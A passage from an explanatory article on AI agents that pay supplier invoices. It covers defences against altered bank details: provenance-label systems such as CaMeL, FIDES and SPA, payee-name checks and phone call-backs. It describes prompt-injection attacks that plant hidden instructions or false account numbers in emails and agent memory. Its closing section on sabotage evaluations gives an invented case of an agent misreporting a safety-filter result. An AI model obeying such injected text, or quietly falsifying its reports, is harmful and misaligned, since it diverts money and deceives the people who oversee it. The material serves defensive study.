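The emails in the last three rows should be identical, including the sender and layout. If the fraudulent ones contain more spelling mistakes or more urgent language, the agent can pass by spotting those signs, which a careful criminal will avoid. If the emails are identical, the agent has to use the record or the phone to tell them apart.

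Some test cases should also let the intruder answer the agent's questions. If the agent emails the supplier, the tester replies "yes" from the supplier's real address. An agent that then pays has failed, even if its question was sensible. Other cases could change the callback number or the payment method along with the account, as the Surfside Beach scammers did.

The tester should read the account number from the payment itself, because the agent's tool calls and evening report can look right even when that number is wrong.

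A single accuracy figure would hide the result. Suppose, as before, that 5 of every 100 requests to change bank details are fraudulent. An agent that pays them all is right 95% of the time, and one that refuses them all is right 5% of the time, though many finance managers would prefer the second. The test should report two error rates: *m*, the share of fraudulent changes that the agent pays, and *r*, the share of genuine changes that it wrongly holds up. If every invoice is for 48,200 euros and each wrongful delay costs *h* euros, the cost per 100 requests is

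5 × *m* × 48,200 + 95 × *r* × *h*.

Paying everything costs 241,000 euros. Holding everything costs 95*h*, where *h* is the cost of one delay, so holding is cheaper if a delay costs less than about 2,540 euros. A day's delay costs far less than that for most invoices, so an agent should be quick to stop and check. A refusal that nobody follows up can cost much more, and so can sending the finance manager so many queries that they start approving everything without looking. The numbers are invented, and a company with small invoices and impatient suppliers would get a different answer, so it needs both rates.

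Fraud is rare in real mail, so a test set of manageable size has to contain a much larger share of it. But if nearly every account change in the test is fraudulent, a developer can get a high score by making the agent refuse all changes. An even split between fraudulent and genuine changes avoids this, and anyone using the results can weight the error rate for each kind by how common it is in their own mail.

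The test also has to be large. If an agent makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. The program that stopped all 480 of Wu and colleagues' attacks could therefore fail on about 0.6% of similar attacks, or more if the four trials with each email tend to succeed or fail together. To show an error rate below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 fraudulent cases with no wrong payments. Those cases have to differ in ways that might matter to the agent, so changing only the supplier's name 3,000 times wouldn't be enough.

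Some cases should run over several invoices. The tester could plant a false account number in the agent's memory in March, end the session, and see where the agent sends the money when a genuine invoice arrives in April. Clerks should work through a sample of the same cases with the same records and phone. Without their results, a company would know how often the agent pays the wrong account, but not whether it does so more often than clerks do.

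## Tracking where each value came from

The program that stopped all 480 of Wu and colleagues' attacks didn't rely on the model to detect them. Several research groups have designed whole agents on that principle. In these agents, ordinary software decides which actions may go ahead, so the protection still works when an email has completely fooled the model. For payments, the software needs a record of where each value came from, called its provenance.

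### Planning before reading

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so anything it reads can change what it does next. In 2023 Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the owner's request and can call tools. The emails go only to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by a name, such as "$email-summary-1".

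Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found in this design, which protects the control flow but not the data flow. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to get the address from the notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

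Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind fixed this in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. Each value carries tags, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. An email policy might allow messages only to trusted recipients and require the user's approval for any others. Because CaMeL leaves the model unchanged, it can protect an agent even when nobody can inspect the model's internals, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

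For the manufacturer's agent, the plan might be:

1. Read the new message.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the order number, the amount and the account number.
3. Look up the purchase order.
4. If the amounts match, prepare a payment to the account number from step 2.
5. Add a line to the evening report.

The privileged model writes all five steps before any model reads the message. A hidden instruction to forward the invoice can't add a sixth step, but it can still affect the values step 2 returns. An invoice with a false account number and no hidden instruction can affect them too.

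### Labels that travel with a value

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which attaches security labels to data and restricts where the data can go. The technique is much older than language models, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on it from 1976. Confidentiality labels record who may read a value, and integrity labels record how much to trust it. Integrity labels matter more for the altered invoice. The simplest system has two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted.

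Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this into a Microsoft system called FIDES. Write *ℓ* for the label on the agent's decision to call a tool, and *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ₙ for the labels on the values it passes to the tool. Their basic policy for actions with real consequences allows the call only if

*ℓ* ⊔ *ℓ*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*ₙ = T,

where ⊔ combines labels and gives U if any of them is U. One untrusted account number is therefore enough to stop a payment, even if the amount and the decision to pay are both trusted.

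The most recent design is *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, August 2026), which has the model write the complete plan at once, in a small language with six kinds of step. Software then follows the labels through the whole plan before any tool runs. If an untrusted value would reach a tool that requires trusted ones, SPA rejects the plan and doesn't let the model revise it, because a model that could keep trying might eventually find a version that passes.

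SPA also keeps labels on values that the agent stores. In Girrens and Wang's opening example, an agent saves an invoice's details on Monday, including an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay. SPA restores the number's original label when the agent retrieves it, so storing the number doesn't make it more trusted. The same method would help against a false note planted in an agent's memory.

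Labels can also spread through decisions. Suppose the plan takes the amount from the purchase order and the account number from the vendor master record, but pays only if the invoice shows the same account. Both values are trusted, but whether the payment happens depends on an untrusted invoice, so under SPA's rules the payment counts as untrusted too. A tool that requires trusted inputs will refuse it, so adding this sensible check could get the plan rejected.

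FIDES can get around this by limiting the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which the policy can accept even though it comes from untrusted text. An intruder who controls the answer can influence whether the supplier gets paid, but can't use it to supply an account number. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests because few of the tasks needed it.

### The invoice from a stranger

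Suppose the manufacturer adopts a policy that the account number for a payment must come from its own records or the supplier's email address on file. A stranger then sends a copy of the invoice from an unrelated address, with an account number ending in 9036.

The email tool tags the message with its actual sender. The quarantined model extracts the account number, and the interpreter gives the number the same tag. At step 4 the interpreter finds that the number came from neither permitted source and stops the payment, even if the quarantined model treated everything in the email as true.

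The policy also blocks lookalike domains, and it should stop the forged email records from Choi and colleagues' test, because the invented second message gets the same tag as the rest of the stranger's email.

### The same invoice from the supplier's account

Now the intruder sends the same invoice from the supplier's hijacked mailbox.

| | Stranger's email | Supplier's hijacked account |
|---|---|---|
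| Account number extracted | Ends in 9036 | Ends in 9036 |
| Source on the label | Unknown address | Supplier's address on file |
| Is the label correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the policy allow the payment? | No | Yes |
| Result | Payment blocked | 48,200 euros go to the intruder |

The label is correct in both cases, because the second message did come from the supplier's account. A label shows where a value came from, not whether it is true. That is usually enough, since a supplier's own mail is nearly always right about its bank details. Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent could trust sender addresses that a mail server has authenticated with DMARC. They don't discuss hijacked accounts, whose messages pass DMARC.

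The manufacturer could instead treat every account number in an email as untrusted, whoever sent it. This stops the fraud, but it also stops every genuine change of bank, because the supplier's genuine emails have the same label as the intruder's. When emails differ only in whether the change is real, a manufacturer that trusts the supplier's emails pays on every fraudulent change (*m* = 1) and holds up no genuine one (*r* = 0). The stricter policy gives *m* = 0 and *r* = 1. Any rule that uses only the label must treat both kinds of email alike, so *m* + *r* always equals 1.

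The stricter policy is still usually better, because short delays do little harm and the agent asks a person a question they can answer instead of making a mistake that no one notices.

SPA pushes its users towards the stricter policy because it checks the plan before the agent has opened any mail. The senders aren't known at that point, so SPA has to give everything the mail tool returns the same label. A company could add another tool that returns only mail from approved suppliers and label its output as trusted, but mail from a supplier's hijacked account would then be trusted too.

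Labels can also be wrong. If an intruder has saved a forged message in the payer's mailbox, an email tool that relies on the "From" line will label the message as the supplier's. A false number entered in the vendor master record would also carry a trusted label from then on, so updates to the record need a policy at least as strict as the one for payments.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

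CaMeL, FIDES and SPA have all stopped nearly every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's original results. In the banking tasks, one of 288 attacks across two models succeeded. CaMeL completed 52.8% of the ordinary banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.5% with o4-mini-high.

Later tests by other groups found CaMeL equally secure but less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a completion rate of 38.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 57.6% for the same model without a defence. Both groups were comparing CaMeL with their own defences, so they had an interest in the outcome, and the tests covered different sets of tasks. But tests of the other designs also found a loss of usefulness.

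| Design | Tasks | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, tested by He and colleagues | Nearly all | 0% | 38.0% | 57.6% with no defence |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | Banking | 0% | 52.5% | 98.8% with no defence |
| SPA with GPT-5.4-nano | All | 0.0% | 29.0% | 53.0% with planning first but no labels |

A stronger model wouldn't recover much of the loss in FIDES's banking tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised the completion rate only from 52.5% to 56.2%. Costa and colleagues classify about 44% of the banking tasks as requiring the agent to read something before it can know what to do, and their policies are meant to block most of those.

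FIDES's perfect score is also weaker evidence about invoices than it looks. FIDES can enforce the formula above, but in the benchmark run Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for the tool that sends money. That policy checked whether the decision to call the tool was trusted, and ignored the labels on the values. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the quarantined model takes a false account number from that bill, the policy allows the payment even when the bill came from a stranger.

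In SPA's results, four of 949 attacks succeeded when the agent planned first but used no labels, all in one banking task. Adding labels stopped those four but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. More than half of all runs ended with a rejected plan, typically because untrusted output from one tool would have gone into a more sensitive one.

AgentDojo contains no attacks that change only a value. Labels add the most protection against those attacks, so these figures, which show a very poor trade-off for labels, understate their benefit. An agent that plans first and has no labels would pay the account ending in 9036 no matter who sent the invoice, and still score almost perfectly on the benchmark.

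Designs that keep the agent more useful tend to do so by letting such values through. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), separate worker agents read outside content and return only values in a specified format. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, and the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% it completed without a defence. The format check can reject a sentence where an account number should be, but it can't distinguish 9036 from 4471 because both have the right format.

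### Testing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, a system built by He and colleagues, lets the agent read everything and then tests what caused each tool call it proposes. It runs the model again from the same point, with the outside text rewritten so that it no longer gives instructions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report ..." If the agent still proposes the call, AttriGuard allows it. If the agent no longer proposes it, AttriGuard concludes that the outside text caused the call and blocks it. If the agent proposes the same tool with different values, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

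This stopped every injected-instruction attack in four standard styles on AgentDojo, with little or no loss of usefulness on most models. The researchers then let an automated attacker refine its text up to 200 times in each of 61 cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker succeeded in four cases (6.6%), compared with 30% to 82% against three other defences.

AttriGuard would not detect the altered invoice, though. The rewriting is designed to preserve facts, including amounts and recipients, so the rewritten invoice would still give an account number ending in 9036. The agent would propose the same payment in both runs, and AttriGuard would allow it. The same would happen even with a stranger's invoice if the agent accepted it as genuine.

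He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user has authorised outside content to fully determine a critical value, and they write that their method alone can't verify whether such content is authentic. This exclusion covers an agent whose job is to pay the account shown on an invoice. Excluding these cases and attacks that only alter text removed 62 of 944 attack cases from their test.

### Inspecting each tool call

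Microsoft describes a commercial approach for agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making custom agents. Before an agent takes any action, Copilot Studio sends the planned action and its parameters to Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, along with the results of earlier steps and details of the email that started the work. Defender then allows or blocks the action.

In one of Microsoft's examples, a finance agent similar to the manufacturer's processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox, enters the payment details in a company record and emails a confirmation to the sender. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge base for sensitive information and email it to the attacker. Defender blocks the search before it runs.

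That search was out of place in the handling of an invoice, but a changed account number would appear in the record update, which the agent performs for every invoice. Defender would receive the new number and could in principle compare it with the old one if an earlier step had looked that up. Microsoft doesn't describe such a comparison or give detection rates, so there is little reason to expect Defender to catch the change. The confirmation email wouldn't help either, because it would go to the hijacked account, where the intruder would see that the change had worked.

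### Policies, lost tasks and approvals

Somebody has to decide which sources an agent may trust for which values, and keep those decisions up to date. CaMeL's developers list this requirement among its main limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Girrens and Wang warn that a wrong policy can admit unsafe plans as well as reject safe ones.

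A forgotten label can do as much damage as a wrong one. In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES treats the output of any unlabelled tool as trusted. If a developer connected the accounts mailbox but forgot to label it, the stranger's invoice would count as trusted company data. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, and they clearly should for an agent that can spend money.

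A fixed plan also limits what the agent can do. If a supplier writes that it has split an order into two invoices, an agent that planned for one can't adapt, and a clerk has to take over. FIDES lets the agent choose each step as it goes, but once its main model has read an untrusted message, the rest of the run normally counts as untrusted. An agent that read the whole day's mail in one run could have its payments blocked after the first invoice. Starting a new run for each invoice would mostly avoid that.

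According to He and colleagues, CaMeL took 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds for the undefended agent, and used about ten times as much input text. The delay would be irritating in a chat window, but it hardly matters for a bill due in thirty days.

When a policy blocks an action, CaMeL and Microsoft's version of FIDES can ask a person to approve it. CaMeL's developers warn of "user fatigue", which Willison explains by saying that people who face constant requests tend to start saying yes to everything. Costa and colleagues call it "confirmation fatigue", and Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, call it "request fatigue". All of them treat it as a known problem but none measures it, so it is unclear how quickly a finance manager would stop reading the requests.

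The number of approval requests depends heavily on the policy. Suppose the manufacturer receives 400 invoices a month, four of them with new bank details, and 5% of such changes are fraudulent (these figures are invented). If the agent needs approval for every account number taken from an email, the finance manager gets 400 requests a month, and one in 2,000 is fraudulent. If the agent instead uses the number on file and asks only when an invoice shows a different one, the manager gets four, and one in 20 is fraudulent. The manager is much more likely to read four requests carefully than 400.

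The approval request should also show the manager what changed. In Microsoft's release, the prompt names the blocked tool and the label that caused the block, and Microsoft calls its approvals "coarse". For an accounts mailbox, the manager would see the same reason for a genuine change of bank as for a false one. A better request would show 4471 and 9036 side by side, with the source of each. The manager would then know what had changed, but still wouldn't know which number was right.

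A rule in the payment database could protect against mistakes by a tired manager as well as a deceived agent. Summers and colleagues propose having the database enforce the order in which a record's status can change. A new user, for example, might have to go from "Created" to "Verified", and they suggest similar rules for paying invoices. The manufacturer's database could block payments to any account without a "Verified" status, even if the agent proposed the payment and the manager approved it. The agent must not be able to set that status, and whoever sets it needs evidence from outside the email.

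## Checking payment details outside the mailbox

An out-of-band check confirms a detail through a channel the message's sender does not control, such as a phone number already on file. For the manufacturer, this means finding out where the supplier banks without relying on either company's email.

The easiest place to check payment details is the vendor master record, which already contains the account ending in 4471. The safest rule is to pay the account in the record whatever the invoice shows, and to use the account number on the invoice only as a sign that something may have changed. Ordinary software can compare the two numbers character by character, so it makes no difference how convincing the email is.

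Checking against the supplier's record fails if the record is wrong. A clerk may have accepted a false number when the supplier signed up, or later accepted a false change by email. An intruder can also first ask to update the supplier's phone number, which sounds harmless, and later send new bank details. A clerk who calls the number on file to confirm them then reaches the intruder. Phone numbers therefore need the same protection as account numbers. New records do too, because an intruder who can get a second record created for the same supplier doesn't need to change the first.

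### What IBAN check digits catch

Payment software usually tests whether an account number is valid, which sounds like a defence against fraud. An IBAN (International Bank Account Number) has two check digits after its country code. These invented German IBANs could belong to the two accounts in the running example:

- The supplier's account: DE92 1234 5678 0000 0044 71
- The intruder's account: DE95 8765 4321 0000 0090 36

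To test the first one, move "DE92" to the end, replace D with 13 and E with 14, and divide by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1:

123456780000004471131492 mod 97 = 1.

If a clerk swaps the last two digits of the account number, typing 17 instead of 71, the remainder is 95 and the software rejects the number. The test catches any error in a single digit and any swap of two different neighbouring digits, because these mistakes never change the number by a multiple of 97.

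The intruder's IBAN passes as well:

876543210000009036131495 mod 97 = 1.

If an intruder only changed the last four digits of the supplier's IBAN to 9036, the new IBAN would fail the test, with a remainder of 66. But the intruder needs a real account to receive the money, and its IBAN passes the test because the bank issued it with correct check digits. Those digits depend only on the other characters in the IBAN and don't show who owns the account.

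### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose the manufacturer receives 10,000 invoices from existing suppliers. Sixty show bank details that differ from the record, and one of those 60 is fraudulent. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports a similar fraud rate, about one in 10,000, but it covers payments of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to invoices. The other numbers in this example are invented.

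One option is a content classifier, software that judges from the text whether an email or invoice looks fraudulent. If it catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine invoices, the expected number of flags is

1 × 0.9 + 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 101.

The other option is to phone the supplier about every change of bank details.

| | Content classifier | Call about every change |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices that somebody has to check | About 101 | 60 |
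| Chance that the fraud is among them | 90% | 100% |
| The same chance if the classifier treats the fraud like any genuine invoice | 1% | 100% |

The last row applies to a well-made message from the supplier's hijacked account. A developer could tune the classifier to flag every message about new bank details, but that would be a less reliable version of the second rule.

At ten minutes each, the 60 calls take ten hours and save 48,200 euros. This assumes that the record is correct and that the call reaches the real supplier. If an intruder has already changed the record to 9036, the fraudulent invoice matches it and isn't among the 60 that prompt a call. If one call in 100 reaches the wrong person, or someone who says yes without checking, the rule catches the fraud 99% of the time, which is still better than the classifier.

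A company that uses the rule may still want a classifier for other frauds, such as invoices from invented suppliers, for which it has no record to check against.

### Calls, second approvers and waiting periods

The caller should use a phone number that was on file before the request arrived and ask the supplier to read out its account number. If the caller reads out the new account number and asks "is that right?", a busy person may say yes without checking.

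A phone check is also safer when the payer places the call. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money to the wrong place?* (2026), a post by a company that sells payment verification, recalls the 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup. An employee joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them AI-generated, and approved 15 transfers worth about $25 million. A cloned voice is much less useful when the payer calls, because the attacker then has to control the phone line as well. Criminals sometimes take over a mobile number by persuading the phone company to issue a new SIM card, so a company switchboard is usually a better choice.

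Whoever confirms the bank details by phone also needs to get them from somewhere other than the compromised inbox. If an AI agent answers the supplier's phone and looks up the details in that inbox, the intruder may have planted what it finds.

Advice differs on when to call. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, in its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), encourages French banks to remind customers to call back in case of doubt. That is reasonable for consumers, but the altered invoice gives a clerk no reason for doubt. Eftsure recommends independently confirming every new payee and every change of bank details, whoever or whatever asked for it. Eftsure has a commercial interest in that advice, but it is the right rule for this fraud.

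A second approver adds less protection if both people look at the same email. If each approver misses half of all frauds and their mistakes are independent, a quarter of frauds get past both. If both rely on the same convincing message, they will tend to miss the same frauds, and close to half will get through. The second person should therefore look at different evidence, such as the note of the phone call and the old and new account numbers. Using two copies of the same model to approve a payment has the same weakness.

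A waiting period delays payments to an account for some days after the payment details change. Belgian banks similarly let customers raise their transfer limits only after a delay, according to Febelfin, the country's banking federation. The delay causes little trouble when an invoice isn't due for thirty days, but it achieves nothing by itself, because the supplier won't miss its money before the due date. The manufacturer should use the wait to notify the supplier of the change by post, or by text message to a number on file, so that the supplier can object.

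Some companies send a few cents to the new account and ask the recipient to confirm the exact amount. If the reply comes by email, it shows only that the person writing the emails can see the new account, and an intruder who set up the account can see it too.

### Matching the payee's name to the account

The payee's bank has a record of who holds the account, and an intruder in a mailbox can't change that record. In the UK, Confirmation of Payee lets a payer check the name on an account before sending money. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that over 320 organisations offer the service, which covers more than 99% of payments through the Faster Payments system and runs over two million checks a day.

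European Union law has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check, Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025. Banks in the other member states have until 9 July 2027. Kirchmann describes the process in *Verification of Payee*, an article for the Euro Banking Association. The payer gives its bank a name and an account number. The bank sends them to the payee's bank, which compares them with its own data and returns a result. The payer then decides whether to go ahead.

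The European Payments Council's *Public consultation on the Verification Of Payee Scheme Rulebook* lists the possible results as a match, a close match, no match, or a check that isn't possible. For a close match, the payer sees the name on the account. If the manufacturer enters the supplier's name with the intruder's account number, and that account is in a stranger's name, the result should be "no match".

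This check targets altered invoices. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes the target as a case where the payer knows the payee but the fraudster has chosen the account number.

But the check depends on the name the payer enters. An intruder can change the name as well as the account, by writing that a collections company now handles the supplier's payments. If the manufacturer enters that company's name, the check will show an exact match. The manufacturer therefore has to take the name from its vendor master record, not from the invoice. Even then, an intruder may find an account whose name is close enough to the supplier's to pass. EU law also allows a check against a company's tax number or another official identifier if both banks support it, and these would be harder to imitate than a trade name.

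Genuine payments often fail the name check. Kirchmann explains that banks have no common rule for comparing names, that companies trade under several names, and that some payment systems cut long names short. The check may also cover only a main account when the supplier uses a sub-account. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* cites French figures from the first month, when 80% of 180 million checks gave a full or partial match. About 36 million gave neither, and fraud can explain only a tiny part of them.

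At a failure rate of one in five, the check would flag about 12 genuine changes among the 60 accounts, along with the one fraudulent change. Calling only those 13 suppliers would save 47 calls, or about eight hours, but it would miss any intruder who had found a matching name. It seems better to call all 60 suppliers and hold the payment when the match fails, even if the call goes well.

The law also requires banks to let a payer authorise the payment after a warning, and it lets businesses opt out of the check when they submit many payments together, which is how many companies pay their suppliers. Even if it opts out, the manufacturer can run the check once, when somebody proposes a change to the record. The French report adds that the service isn't available for some international and foreign-currency transfers.

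A company that pays despite a warning will probably bear the loss. Under the EU rules, a bank that ran the check properly isn't liable for a payment to the wrong account number, but it must refund the payer if its failure to run the check caused the mistake. The UK's mandatory reimbursement scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and some charities, up to £85,000 per claim, so it wouldn't help a large manufacturer.

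The United States is further behind. The Federal Reserve introduced a name verification tool for financial institutions in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026).

### Do name checks reduce fraud?

The Payment Systems Regulator calls Confirmation of Payee "a significant success story in preventing fraud" but gives no measured fall in fraud. UK totals don't show whether these name checks reduced it either. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from Frontier Economics, found that the monthly value of scams in which victims authorise a payment themselves was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. It attributes much of the fall to the reimbursement rule that began in October 2024, and it didn't evaluate name checks.

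PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* reports the opposite trend for 2025, using data from the trade body UK Finance. Frontier Economics attributes the difference mostly to timing, because UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, which can be long after the scam. UK Finance's figures also include business and international payments. Neither series counts altered invoices separately. In an investment scam, the victim often pays the account they meant to pay, so a name check can't be expected to stop it.

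Il Sole 24 Ore's *Payments* reports, from Bank of Italy figures, that Italy's fraud rate for instant transfers was 38% lower in the second half of 2025 than in the first. The Bank credits prevention and awareness measures that followed the EU regulation, including the name check. But the check was compulsory for less than half of the second half-year. The rate was also 53% lower than a year earlier, which means it had already fallen by about 24% before the half-year in which the check arrived, so something else was clearly helping.

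The French evidence is less encouraging, though equally hard to interpret. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement (2025) expected the new check to reduce the fraudulent substitution of account numbers. According to its next annual report, transfer fraud by diversion rose 62% by value in 2025, but the check was compulsory for only the last twelve weeks of that year, so the 2026 figures will be a much fairer test. French police also learned of 640 cases of false transfer orders against organisations in 2025, with losses of 43 million euros. The two main methods were changing bank details and impersonating a senior executive.

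A survey commissioned by Latvijas Banka in February 2026 found that 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the check, and half of those said it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. The central bank runs one of these services. An incorrect transfer can be a typing mistake, so the survey is better evidence that the check catches errors than that it stops criminals.

The main argument for using name matching against altered invoices is that it relies on information the intruder doesn't control, so an account in a stranger's name should fail the check. How much money it saves companies is still unknown.

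### What the agent may do

An agent can do most of the work in this process without deciding where the money goes. The simplest way to arrange this is to have its payment tool accept only a purchase order number and an amount. The payment software then finds the supplier from the order and copies the account number from the vendor master record, so the agent can't enter a wrong account number, whatever it has read.

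| Action | May the agent do it? |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice and match it to a purchase order | Yes |
| Propose a payment to a supplier on record | Yes |
| Report that an invoice shows different bank details | Yes |
| Enter an account number into a payment | No, the software copies it from the record |
| Choose the phone number for the call | No, the software displays the number on file |
| Mark new bank details as verified | No, the person who made the call does this |
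| Change the vendor master record | No, a second person approves the change |

When the altered invoice arrives, the agent reports that it shows account 9036. The software holds the payment and shows a clerk both account numbers and the supplier's phone number. The clerk calls, the supplier says it hasn't changed banks, and the manufacturer pays account 4471. This setup also protects against a hidden instruction in an invoice, since an agent that followed it could not enter the new account. Provenance labels can enforce the same separation inside the agent, but here the payment software enforces it even if the agent has no labels.

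Eftsure recommends giving the agent its own identity, with only the access its task requires, rather than letting it inherit an employee's permissions. It also advises recording activity at the boundary of the system, because a manipulated agent may produce a log that makes the wrong action look normal. If the agent's login can edit supplier records through another screen, the safeguards in the table above are useless.

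The software also has to hold the payment when a name check fails. PYMNTS reports that account checks are moving into the software businesses use to start payments, so an agent may soon receive the results directly. If the agent could still authorise a payment after a "no match" result, it would be no safer than a clerk who ignores the warning.

An intruder might still get the agent to write "already confirmed by phone" beside a proposed change, hoping the clerk will skip the call, so the screen should keep the agent's comments separate from the verified facts. The intruder could also send dozens of false changes to wear the staff down. A false amount needs a different check, against the order and the delivery.

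### Signed invoices and payment protocols for agents

A supplier can digitally sign an invoice with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key signed that exact invoice. Changing one digit of the account number makes the signature invalid.

If the supplier keeps the key in its invoicing system, an intruder who controls only its mailbox can't produce a signed invoice with 9036 on it. This improves on DKIM, where the mail service signs whatever the hijacked account sends. But the payer has to reject unsigned invoices from that supplier, or the intruder will send one. The payer also has to know which key belongs to the supplier, since a company with a similar name can get a valid key too.

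An intruder who gets into the invoicing system can change the bank details there, and every invoice will then go out with a false account number and a valid signature. The signature shows which key signed the document, but not that the supplier's staff chose the account number or that the supplier owns the account. An intruder who controls a mailbox may be able to get into the invoicing system by resetting a password, because many services send reset links by email.

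Structured electronic invoices travel between accounting systems as data, which keeps them out of the mailbox. Belgium has required them for most domestic trade between businesses since January 2026, usually over a network called Peppol. An intruder can still email the customer to say that the bank details on the last invoice are out of date.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signatures for purchases by AI agents. In the original design, the merchant signs a list of the goods and the price, and the buyer signs it to approve the purchase. A buyer who won't be present can sign an instruction in advance, with limits the agent has to stay within, such as a maximum price. Another signed record shows the bank or card network that an agent took part.

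These signatures would help in a dispute about whether the buyer authorised a purchase. In the running example nobody disputes that, and an intruder in the merchant's signing system could supply a validly signed request with the wrong account. The manufacturer could limit its advance approval to the account ending in 4471, but it would have to get that number from a trusted source, which again means the vendor master record. AP2's first version concentrated on card payments, where the invoice has no bank account number to replace, and left bank transfers for later.

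### Details that no register can confirm

Many other details have no equivalent of the bank's name check. A criminal with access to a customer's mailbox can change only the delivery address in a genuine order and collect the goods. Address databases can confirm that a building exists, but not that the customer wants the goods delivered there.

The seller can compare the delivery address with those on earlier orders and call about any new address. This requires more calls than checking bank accounts because customers change delivery addresses more often. If 10% of 10,000 orders go to a new address, the seller has to make 1,000 calls instead of 60. A seller might reasonably call only about valuable goods that are easy to resell, and accept some losses on the rest.

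Contract terms are even harder to check. Changing "30 days" to "90 days", or deleting the word "not", can cost more than a diverted invoice. The best reference is the last version the company itself saved. Software can compare that version with the new draft and list every difference, including any missing from the other side's tracked changes. Once both sides have agreed on a text, each can compute the hash of its copy, a short string that changes if any character in the file does, and read it to the other by phone before signing.

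Comparing a detail with an earlier copy works only if both sides have already settled that detail. Terms are supposed to change during a negotiation, so even if the software finds every altered clause, a person still has to decide which changes are acceptable. When a detail appears for the first time, such as a price in a new quotation, there is no earlier copy, so the reader has to ask whoever agreed it or judge from the content alone whether it is right.

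## Tests of whether a model slips small harmful changes into its work

In the frauds described so far, someone outside the company supplies a false value and the agent passes it on. An agent could also make the harmful change itself, in work its owner trusts it to do properly. Barracuda's example of planted documentation falls between the two, because an outsider plans the change and the coding assistant makes it.

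A sabotage evaluation tests whether a model can, or does, harm its assigned work while appearing to do it properly. Much of the recent testing concerns models that help build and check other models. AI companies already rely heavily on such help. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

Suppose an AI company tests two filters that block dangerous requests to its chatbot, trying each on 100 such requests, to decide which to install. Filter A blocks 91 and filter B blocks 84, but the agent asked to write up the results reports 81 for filter A. The company therefore installs filter B, which lets through 16 dangerous requests in every 100 instead of 9. This example is invented, but Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, also gives altered safety research results as an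 example of the threat.

The report on the filters passes its normal checks because it covers both filters, the text agrees with the table, and the recommendation follows from the numbers. A large change would do less damage, because a manager who received a garbled report would ask for a new one. The harm depends on the company accepting the work, so nearly all of it has to be good. A single wrong digit also looks like a typo, so a manager who found it would have little reason to suspect anything else.

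### How a sabotage evaluation works

The researchers choose an ordinary task and a way to check whether the model has done it. They also define a harmful outcome in advance, such as the company installing the worse filter. They then score each run separately on the task and on the harmful outcome.

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Work passes its normal checks | Successful sabotage, or an unlucky mistake | Good work |
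| Work fails its normal checks | Damage that the owner is likely to stop | Ordinary failure |

The researchers have to count the runs in which the work passes and the harm also occurs (the top left cell), because that number can't be worked out from the two separate averages. If the work passes in 80% of runs and the harm occurs in 30%, both could happen in anywhere from 10% to 30% of runs.

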